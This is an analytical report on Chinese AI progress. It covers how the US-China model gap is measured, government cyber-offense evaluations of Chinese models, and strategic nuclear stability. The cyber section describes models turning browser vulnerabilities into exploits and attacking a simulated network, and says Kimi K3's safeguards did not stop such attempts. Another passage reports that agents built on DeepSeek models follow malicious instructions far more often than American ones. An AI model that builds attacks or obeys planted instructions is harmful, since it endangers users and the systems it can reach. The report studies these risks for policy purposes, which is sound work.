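# Chinese AI progress: its effects on strategic stability and on the regulation of censorship and information manipulation

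## Chinese AI progress since 2025 and how it is measured

Nearly all of the most capable AI models come from companies in the United States and China. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead. Since January 2025, Chinese developers including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax have followed, months behind by most estimates. Governments care about this gap for two reasons. AI may change the odds of war between nuclear powers, above all the United States and China. Chinese models also carry the Chinese government's restrictions on speech into other countries, where influence campaigns use AI to write and spread their material. How serious either problem is depends partly on what Chinese models can do and how many people use them.

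### How developers build and release a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns one piece of text into another. Developers set these numbers in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a vast body of text and picks up most of its general knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model answers and what it declines to say. Much of post-training now consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Post-training alone can improve a model substantially. Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, which it released in June 2026. The company credits all of the newer model's gains to post-training, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding,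 Cybersecurity*.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It becomes contentious when the stronger model's owner has not agreed to it. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, uses the term "adversarial distillation" for Chinese developers' use of this method to copy American models' abilities at a fraction of the original cost. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Michael Horowitz cites accusations of more than 24,000 fake accounts and 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models.

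Developers can release a model in two ways. The first is to keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests through a website or a programming interface (API), which allows the developer to filter requests, watch for abuse and cut a customer off. The second is to publish the weights. Anyone can download, run and alter such an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it. American companies mostly sell access to their frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given date, while Chinese companies have mostly published the weights of theirs.

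### From DeepSeek R1 to the models of late 2026

In January 2025, DeepSeek, a company little known outside the field, released R1. The news wiped about $1 trillion off American technology stocks, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). That September, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, published its first evaluation of Chinese systems. According to its parent agency, NIST, the evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

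By early 2026, DeepSeek had several Chinese competitors. Zhipu released GLM-5, which can run on chips from the Chinese firm Huawei, on 11 February, and Moonshot, ByteDance and Alibaba followed with upgrades within weeks. DeepSeek released V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, in late April, but markets barely reacted. V4 soon lost its lead among Chinese models. GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, scored 51 on an index that combines several benchmarks, compared with 44 for both V4 and MiniMax-M3 and 43 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). Moonshot then released Kimi K3 on 16 July.

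GLM-5.3 followed in August, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in September. By late October the highest-scoring Chinese model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the company had not yet released. GLM-5.4 came out on 2 December and MiniMax-M4 on 3 December. No single Chinese company has kept the national lead for more than a few months.

### How CAISI arrived at eight months

The statement that China is some number of months behind means that the best Chinese model of today performs about as well as the best American model did that many months ago. To say so, an evaluator has to put models from different dates on one scale. CAISI (2026), in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, did this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, on the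 assumption that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of passing is one half. The fitting procedure searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the observed passes and failures. CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five domains, weighting the domains equally and the benchmarks within each domain equally.

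| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
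| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| All | Fitted score | 800 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

The fitted scores in the last row use a scale like that of chess ratings, on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. A later report on Kimi K3, by CAISI and its British counterpart, gives the scale as a tenfold increase in the odds per 400 points. That is a factor of about 3.16 per 200 points, so the two statements agree apart from rounding.

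V4 is rated at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1260, a difference of 460 points. Since 10 raised to the power 460/400 is about 14, GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4's odds of solving any given task. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are one to one, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 to one and it succeeds about 93% of the time. One unit of θ corresponds to roughly 174 points, so θ − δ is about 2.65 for GPT-5.5 on this task, and the formula also gives 93%.

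To convert the score gap into months, CAISI plotted the scores of leading models against their release dates, using 35 models and 16 benchmarks in all, and fitted separate trend lines to the American and Chinese models. The American line runs about eight months ahead. A direct comparison also gives a gap of about eight months, since V4 performs much like OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about that old at the time. If the American frontier rose from roughly V4's level to GPT-5.5's in those eight months, it gained nearly 60 points a month, so the ±28 margin on V4's score equals only about two weeks of progress.

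The statistical error is small, and the choice of tests affects the result far more. V4 beats Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks but scores 199 points lower overall because it does badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, which make up half of the total under CAISI's weighting. For the cyber benchmark, CAISI ran V4 on only a subset of the tasks and estimated its result on the full set. The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. This fits V4 poorly, because it is at or near the frontier in mathematics but far behind in hacking and unfamiliar programming work.

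### Why the estimates disagree

DeepSeek's own account of V4 was more favourable. Its technical paper, quoted by Chris McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, put the lag at "approximately 3 to 6 months", and on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 roughly matched American models only two months old. The difference from CAISI's results probably comes from the choice of tests rather than a faulty set-up, since CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance and reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond. Developers can train towards public benchmarks, deliberately or because the questions have leaked into the training data, but not towards questions they have never seen.

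Outsiders cannot check whether a private test's questions are fair, whether its grading works or whether its tasks happen to suit American models. CAISI created PortBench and is part of the Department of Commerce, which promised in NIST's announcement of the first DeepSeek evaluation to "ensure continued U.S. leadership in AI". A Chinese developer therefore has some reason to distrust PortBench scores. The objection is weaker for ARC-AGI-2, which an independent foundation maintains and on which V4 also did badly.

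A private company, Artificial Analysis (2026), has since found a similar pattern. In October 2026 it rebuilt its index so that 60% of it rests on private test sets or withheld answers. The gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader grew from 3 points to 12, counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as open. The best model whose weights were actually available trailed the leader by 26 points. GLM-5.3 fell from 60 on the older index, where Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* ranks it eighth, to 32 on the new one, below the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. The company also added harder programming and research tasks, so the result cannot show how much of the earlier closeness came from training to the test. The gap is widest on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard reasoning and knowledge questions, and on Terminal-Bench-Science, in which models carry out scientific research tasks. But Kimi K3.1 Pro had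 the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the index's two coding tests.

The four-month figure compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated the gap at 4.4 months, as Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported in September 2026. It used data from the evaluator METR on the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy, but Epoch AI, a research group with no such campaign, got nearly the same answer. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* calculates how long the best open models take to match the best closed ones on its own index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method behind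 that index, which resembles CAISI's but uses a model's overall score on each benchmark. Since the best open models are mostly Chinese, the gap between open and closed models is a fair proxy for the gap between Chinese and American ones, though it becomes less reliable as Chinese companies begin to withhold the weights of their best systems.

The 3% gap that Chinese media reported in October is a difference in performance rather than a length of time. The figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, an American research firm. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) compares it with 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The firm's June figure was 6%, and a July article, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), connects it with the public ranking LiveBench. Such a percentage depends almost entirely on how hard the test is. In CAISI's table, V4 is 6% below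 GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond, where both are near the maximum score, and 44% below it on PortBench in the same month.

China Daily also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who puts the lag at two to three months. But another interviewee, Yu Xiaohui, former head of a Chinese government research academy, sees weaknesses in tool use and difficult reasoning, roughly the same areas where CAISI found them.

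The lag also changes over time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier, a shorter lag than V4's. By late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a possible lag of up to nine months, which it linked to American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation.

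The Chinese technology site Huxiu reported on 8 December that no Chinese model remained in Artificial Analysis' top ten. According to its article *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), the best American score had risen by 7 points since late October and the best Chinese score by 1, widening the gap from 12 points to 18. The test had not changed in between, so the widening is real. It is harder to say how long it will last, because all three leading American companies had released new models in November. Huxiu notes that American laboratories now use their own models to speed up research and have far more computing power. It cites an estimate that by the end of the year OpenAI and Anthropic will each control at least 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek. Even so, it calls the fall out of the top ten temporary, and expects that losing American chips and distillation will push Chinese companies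 to develop their own research methods.

The evidence seems to best support a lag of six to nine months for Chinese models on hard tasks that developers have not seen in advance. The lag can shrink to almost nothing on familiar public tests, and many ordinary uses seem more like those tests than like the hard, unseen tasks.

### Kimi K3 and cyberattack

Hacking is the AI ability that bears most directly on security, and the British and American governments have tested it together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the model's release by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, used a benchmark of 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Models had to turn each vulnerability into a working attack, with credit for partial progress. Kimi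 K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The institutes also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two strongest American models completed it in six and seven. The network had no defenders, and its builders had deliberately included a path through it. UK AISI and CAISI therefore concluded only that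 Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

The Decoder suggests that distillation explains why a model so strong on general benchmarks did so poorly here. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a developer who trained on Claude's answers would collect few examples of that skill. This conjecture is plausible, but later events make it less reassuring. GLM-5.3 came out within weeks, and CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had first done five months earlier. They work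 for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but others found a similar jump. Japan's AI safety institute measured more than twice the previous model's ability to write attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the firm's best result for an openly available model, though still behind the leaders.

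In November, a joint report by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party said that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to be safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's measurements only partly support this. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 at the level closed frontier models had reached six to seven months earlier. The committees' claim that such a lag is no longer safe is better supported, because a model six months behind the frontier can now build working attacks without help.

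### Capability or rank

CNAS argues more generally that the threat an AI system poses to a country depends on what the system can do. A Chinese model that can run a cyber campaign on its own, suppress dissent at scale or tie developing countries to Chinese infrastructure is a threat even if an American model would do the job better. In CNAS's view, ranking Chinese systems against American ones also misleads policymakers, because it encourages complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. CNAS therefore wants governments to ask what Chinese systems can already do in three domains: the "kinetic" (military force, hacking and biological weapons), the "cognitive" (censorship, surveillance, espionage and influence campaigns) and the economic and technological. In each, it expects harm to come either from the Chinese state's direct use of AI or from the worldwide spread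 of cheap, open Chinese models and the dependence that follows.

Usage data support the argument. China Daily reported that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most used model in the month to early October on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Presumably few of those users needed the best model in the world. Horowitz argues that governments and armies may likewise get more value from a good-enough system they can deploy widely than from a better one they cannot.

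The framework is less clear about where danger begins. It refers to capability thresholds, but "formidable" and "contribute meaningfully" are too vague for a tester to apply. DeepSeek R1 scored 38.6% on a virology test on which the human average was 22.6%, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of the report. That score doesn't establish whether R1 would help someone make a weapon. The summary's finding that agents built on DeepSeek models are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions is a comparison with American models. The Chinese editors object that the whole report starts from American interests and a confrontational mindset. They are partly right, because a purely absolute standard would flag the stronger American models first. CNAS avoids that result by tracing the gravest risks to the Communist Party's control over Chinese companies. That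 may be right, but capability tests can't settle an argument about who holds the technology.

Rank also matters more than CNAS acknowledges wherever one side's gain depends on what tools the other side has. Military advantage is relative almost by definition. In cybersecurity, a lead of a few months gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it first to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. The defenders had about five months before anyone could download a model with comparable skills.

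## What strategic stability means to Washington and Beijing

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear rivals have little reason to strike first, even in a crisis, or to enter an arms race. The American and Chinese governments now both use the phrase to describe the relationship they want, but they mean different things by it. Their nuclear forces were changing well before Chinese AI companies attracted worldwide attention.

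### The parts of strategic stability

Strategic stability rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A country that has it can wait in a crisis rather than strike first, and its rival has little to gain by attacking. A counterforce strike, an attack on the other side's nuclear forces, is meant to take that ability away.

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, explained the danger in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with the example of an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Each would prefer that the other leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Knowing that the other is thinking the same makes shooting more likely. Schelling concluded that stability depends on whether either side could destroy the other's ability to hit back by striking first, so equal forces alone do not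 keep the peace.

Later theorists distinguished three kinds of stability. First-strike stability depends only on the weapons, and is high when neither side could avoid terrible retaliation by attacking first. In a 1989 study for the RAND Corporation, Glenn Kent and David Thaler distinguished it from crisis stability, which also depends on fear, false alarms and the time leaders have to decide. Arms-race stability is high when neither side has much reason to add weapons in response to those the other has or may soon build.

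An invented example shows how these can diverge. Suppose country A knows where country B's 20 missiles are and can destroy each one with 90% probability. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that A destroys all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. That leaves an 88% chance that B can fire at least one missile back, which is probably enough to deter A's leaders. If A then builds interceptors that stop 80% of the missiles fired at it, each of B's missiles has a 2% chance of surviving the attack and getting through (0.1 × 0.2), and the chance that none does is 0.98^20, or about 67%.

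B could respond by building 80 more missiles, which would bring A's chance of escaping retaliation back down to about 13%. That would calm a crisis, since B would have less reason to fear a surprise attack and A would have less hope of carrying one out. But A would see an arsenal five times as large and might well build more missiles and interceptors. Or B could keep its 20 missiles and prepare to fire them as soon as its sensors indicate an attack. All 20 would be in the air before A's missiles landed, and A's interceptors would have only about a 1% chance of stopping them all. This would give A less reason to build up its own arsenal, but a faulty sensor could start a nuclear war.

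Schelling and Morton Halperin accepted in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that good arms control might sometimes mean more weapons of certain kinds. Strategic stability is therefore different from parity. Two countries with 100 exposed missiles each are equal but in great danger, while a much smaller arsenal can deter a larger one if enough of it would survive a first strike. Stability also doesn't require good relations, since the United States and the Soviet Union both had secure retaliatory forces through decades of hostility. And it doesn't guarantee peace. If both sides are confident that nuclear war is out of the question, one of them may think a conventional war is safe to start, a problem known as the stability–instability paradox.

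### The broad and narrow Chinese meanings

In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, a Chinese technical expert describes two schools of thought in China. One, which the essay associates with Men Honghua of Tongji University, treats strategic stability as the overall stability of relations between states, with nuclear weapons as one factor among many. This view is influential among Chinese diplomats and international relations scholars, and it helps explain why general political topics appear on the agenda of nuclear talks. The smaller school, made up largely of technical and military specialists, defines strategic stability almost as Schelling's successors do, as low incentives to launch a nuclear attack or engage in an arms race.

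Even the narrow school looks beyond nuclear weapons to missile defence, cyberattacks on nuclear command and control, and American efforts to find Chinese submarines and mobile missiles. These threats matter because second-strike capability depends on how many missiles can survive and reach their targets. Conventional weapons matter too. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese officials have said privately that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack on its nuclear forces.

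American experts also disagree among themselves. Some regard China's ability to retaliate as a fact the United States can't change, while others refuse to accept being vulnerable. The second group favours "damage limitation", a combination of counterforce weapons, tracking and missile defence meant to reduce the damage China could do in retaliation. It also cites the stability–instability paradox, fearing that China would use conventional forces more boldly if it were sure of its nuclear deterrent. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) took the first view, judging that both governments will have the resources to keep each other's societies vulnerable for the foreseeable future. The size of the two economies makes that hard to dispute, though either side could still believe for a time that it had found a way to escape vulnerability.

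### What the leaders agreed in 2026

On 14 May 2026, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing to build "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) that Xi described this as stability based on cooperation, with competition "within proper limits", manageable differences and a peace that both sides can expect to last. His explanation did not mention nuclear weapons. In the ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), Wang added the next day that both sides must respect each other's political systems and "core interests" and abide by the three joint communiqués, the founding documents of their relations, issued between 1972 and 1982. He also called Taiwan the most important issue between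 them.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) used the same phrase, adding "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", but did not define it. The fact sheet called two new boards for trade and investment the "cornerstone" of the agreement, and mentioned nuclear weapons only in connection with Iran and North Korea. Trump told reporters that he had also proposed "denuclearization" to Xi, but *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) points out that Wang's account did not mention nuclear arms control.

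When Xi visited Washington in September, the formula became "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026). "Respect", which Wang had stressed in May, was new and came first.

The nuclear meaning returned on 19 November, when Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. They committed to "maintaining strategic stability", repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The statement set out no limits on weapons and no steps towards any, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Daryl Kimball called the result "useful but woefully insufficient" in the Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The three countries have held a formal nuclear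 dialogue with Britain and France since 2010, without tangible results on arms control. More promisingly, Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will negotiate.

### What each side gains from its definition

The broad meaning gives Beijing recognition and time. Liu argues in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* that China wanted to move the vocabulary of the relationship away from "strategic competition", and could concede some purchases of American goods in return. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai similarly predicts that the new phrase will "dilute the narrative of competition".

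The broad meaning also gives China leverage. If stability includes Taiwan, Beijing can treat American arms sales to the island as a breach and withhold nuclear talks in response. In July 2024 it ended talks on nuclear risk after such sales. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the message from Chinese officials that year was that the two countries should stabilise their political relationship before taking on nuclear issues. After the May summit Trump said he was holding back an arms package for Taiwan, worth about $14 billion according to Reuters, and called it "a very good negotiating chip". His secretary of state insisted that policy on Taiwan had not changed.

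Washington benefits from limiting talks to nuclear risk, since they then cover China's growing arsenal and its secrecy but leave out Taiwan and export controls. The United States usually asks for transparency, which China considers unfair because its arsenal is so much smaller, according to China-US Focus. The objection has some force. A weaker power loses more than a stronger one by revealing where its weapons are, and China long kept the size of its arsenal secret so that no attacker could be sure of having destroyed every missile.

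History has also made reciprocity a sensitive issue. In the early 1990s, China showed American scientists around its nuclear weapons laboratory and test site. The United States had indicated that it would host Chinese scientists at its Nevada test site but then refused, according to the Brookings essay. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pushing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites in October 2026.

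Each definition creates a problem for the side that prefers it. Under its approach, China tends to suspend nuclear talks when relations are bad, which is when the talks are most useful. American officials who ask China to discuss stability in the narrow sense have to explain why their own missile defence should be exempt.

### The forces on each side

The United States has about six times as many warheads as China, and far more of them are ready for use. The figures below come mainly from Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, and from the longer study of China by Kristensen and colleagues.

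| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads available for use | about 3,700 | about 620 |
| Of these, deployed with missiles or at bomber bases | about 1,770 | perhaps 34 |
| Intercontinental missile launchers on land | 400, all in silos | about 475, including some 350 new silos |
| Road-mobile intercontinental launchers | none | most of the remaining 125 or so |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 14 | 6 |

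China has more land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles than the United States, but some may be empty. The Pentagon believes that China has put missiles in more than 100 of the 320 silos in three new fields in its northern deserts. Kristensen and colleagues searched commercial satellite images and found no widespread loading, though they could have missed it. They reach their estimate of 620 Chinese warheads only by assigning up to 160 to these silos, so a large part of the estimate depends on weapons that nobody outside government has seen.

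The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. An earlier projection of about 1,500 by 2035, which its last three annual reports have omitted, would still be less than half of today's American stockpile. American officials who call China a coming nuclear "peer" must therefore mean something other than the size of its arsenal. One of them, who was then deputy head of US Strategic Command, pointed to the readiness of the forces in the field.

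Submarines are the traditional protection against a counterforce strike because they are hard to find. China has been refitting its six missile submarines with the JL-3, which has a longer range than the older JL-2. The JL-2 could not reach the continental United States from waters near China. Kristensen and Korda note that submarines can also make a crisis worse, because a missile fired from near a country's coast arrives much sooner than one fired from another continent.

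The most important number is how many Chinese weapons would survive an American first strike, and no public source gives it. Kristensen and colleagues think China could retaliate with at least some missiles after any attack, because it keeps launchers in tunnels spread across vast mountain areas. Chinese researchers cited in the Brookings essay conclude that their country's retaliatory capability is "indeed limited". Both views can be right, because a few surviving missiles would be catastrophic for an undefended country but might not get past a missile defence system.

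### No first use and launch on warning

China has long said that it will never use nuclear weapons first, "at any time and under any circumstances", and it repeated the policy in a white paper in November 2025. The United States has no such policy. The Pentagon thinks that Beijing would probably still consider using nuclear weapons first if a conventional defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's rule. Nobody can test China's promise in advance, but its practice of storing nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles has made the promise more believable, because it keeps China from launching a surprise attack quickly.

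That practice may be changing. The Pentagon says China is moving to launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors detect an incoming attack but before it lands. China calls this an "early warning counterstrike". Its satellites can reportedly spot an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes, and large ground radars can then confirm the report. A missile from the United States takes around half an hour to arrive, so China's leaders would have perhaps 20 minutes to decide whether to launch. In an exercise in November 2021, a Chinese missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. The commander could have moved his troops but ordered an immediate launch.

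Kristensen and colleagues don't regard this as proof of a new doctrine. The battalion may not have had a nuclear role, and China could be preparing only to disperse its forces and launch quickly if it has to. The United States and Russia have kept missiles ready to launch on warning for decades and call the practice stabilising. The silos give China a reason to adopt launch on warning, since a fixed silo that satellites can photograph is an easier target than a truck in a tunnel. Launch on warning is compatible with no first use only if the warning is correct, because a missile that China fired in retaliation after a false alarm would be the first one used.

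### Golden Dome

In January 2025 Trump ordered a missile defence system for the United States, later named Golden Dome, to stop attacks "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". Guo Xiaobing, a Chinese security scholar cited in the Brookings essay, noted that the United States had never before publicly aimed such a system at its main rivals. From the Chinese point of view, the essay argues, the United States was openly abandoning strategic stability. Xi and Putin condemned the plan as a threat to global stability soon after the May 2026 summit, according to Asia Society's *China 5*.

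The plan has since become more modest. In September 2026 the general in charge, Michael Guetlein, said the priority was defence against a rogue state or a "coercive decapitation" attack, meaning a surprise strike on US leaders. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), a first stage, due by 2028, will connect existing systems, and a second, due by 2035, will rely on new technology such as directed energy. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty years, but for a system that would carry out the original order in full.

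The most disputed part of Golden Dome is a fleet of interceptors in orbit, which does not yet exist (Scoles, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). Twelve contractors have passed ground tests, and flight tests are to begin in 2027. In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, Lamb and Grego (2026) reject the whole project on both grounds.

Narrower aims and doubtful technology may do little to reassure Beijing. Chinese experts fear an American first strike that destroys most of China's missiles and leaves Golden Dome to intercept the few that remain, as in the example of countries A and B, not that it would stop a full-scale Chinese attack. Intercepting those few missiles would take roughly the kind of system designed to stop a small attack by a rogue state. China also has to decide now what to build for the 2030s, before anyone knows whether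 the interceptors work, and the safe choice for its planners is to assume that they will.

### Changes that began before the recent AI advances

The dispute over missile defence goes back to the Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s, and China's search for survivable weapons began at about the same time. China started digging its three silo fields in March 2020, almost five years before DeepSeek released R1. The Pentagon estimated China's stockpile in the low 200s of nuclear warheads in 2020, above 400 in 2022 and above 600 in 2024. Since 2022 it has also reported that China is moving towards launch on warning.

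China's warhead growth then slowed as its AI progress sped up. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China added only about 20 warheads between January 2025 and January 2026. This is only one year of data, and the slowdown may reflect production limits or the purge of senior officers in the missile force, but it does not support the idea that AI is driving the build-up.

America's programmes to replace its missiles and submarines also predate the current generation of AI. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 after Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep observing its central limits. The Golden Dome missile defence programme dates from the same month as DeepSeek's R1, but it stems from an older argument about whether the United States should accept being vulnerable to nuclear attack.

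AI could still add to these pressures, for instance by helping to track mobile launchers and submarines. Kristensen and Korda assume that its main role in nuclear command and control so far is support work, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and doing routine monitoring.

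## Whether AI could make a disarming nuclear strike possible

A disarming strike is a counterforce strike so complete that the victim cannot retaliate. The argument that AI could make one possible has four premises: AI can find hidden weapons, especially missiles carried on trucks and submarines; the attacker can destroy those weapons before the victim fires them; missile defences can stop the few that survive; and a leader would believe all this firmly enough to order the strike.

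In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware cheap enough for a country with a large lead in AI to meet these conditions. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that deterrence will probably hold. Neither side thinks such a strike is possible today. They disagree about how fast an attacker could build what it needs and whether the victim could keep up.

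### The arithmetic of survivors

Suppose a country has 100 launchers with one missile each, and an attacker destroys each launcher independently with probability p. The expected number of surviving missiles is 100(1 − p), and the chance that none survives is p^100. The last column adds a missile defence that stops 80% of the surviving missiles.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that no missile gets through |
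|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 13% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 98% |

A 99% success rate against each launcher is hard to reach because the attacker has to find the launcher, track it until a weapon arrives, and then hit it. If each step works 99% of the time, the chance of destroying a given launcher (p) is only about 97%. Out of 100 launchers, three survive on average, and the chance that none survives is 5%.

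The formula also assumes that the destruction of each launcher is independent of the others. In practice, launchers share radios, routines and camouflage, and a flaw in any of these could expose them all at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the attacker has found such a flaw and will destroy every launcher, and that otherwise it destroys each one independently with 98% probability. Each launcher's overall chance of being destroyed is still 99%, and the expected number of survivors is still one, but the chance that none survives rises from 37% to about 57%. If the launchers are either all destroyed or all survive, that chance rises to 99%, but the remaining 1% is a catastrophe for the attacker because all 100 missiles survive. Relying on a single algorithm carries the same risk, since one kind of camouflage might defeat it everywhere.

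Missile silos don't move, so their survival depends largely on the accuracy of the attacking warheads. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance now. Two independent warheads per silo raise that to 99%, but an attack on 200 silos would still leave two intact on average and have only a 13% chance of destroying them all. A third warhead per silo raises the chance of destroying them all to about 82%, provided the country under attack doesn't launch its missiles on warning.

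### Mobile missiles

Iraq fired 88 Scud missiles during the 1991 Gulf War. Coalition aircraft flew about 2,400 sorties against the mobile launchers with minimal success, according to the Atlantic Council's *Left of Launch* (2017). Sensors have improved greatly since then. Radar satellites can detect trucks at night and through cloud, but they currently pass over a given area only about once every half-hour, so crews can shelter during each pass and move before the next. A large enough constellation would close those gaps. The United States plans to begin launching one in 2028, according to Pimpale's longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*.

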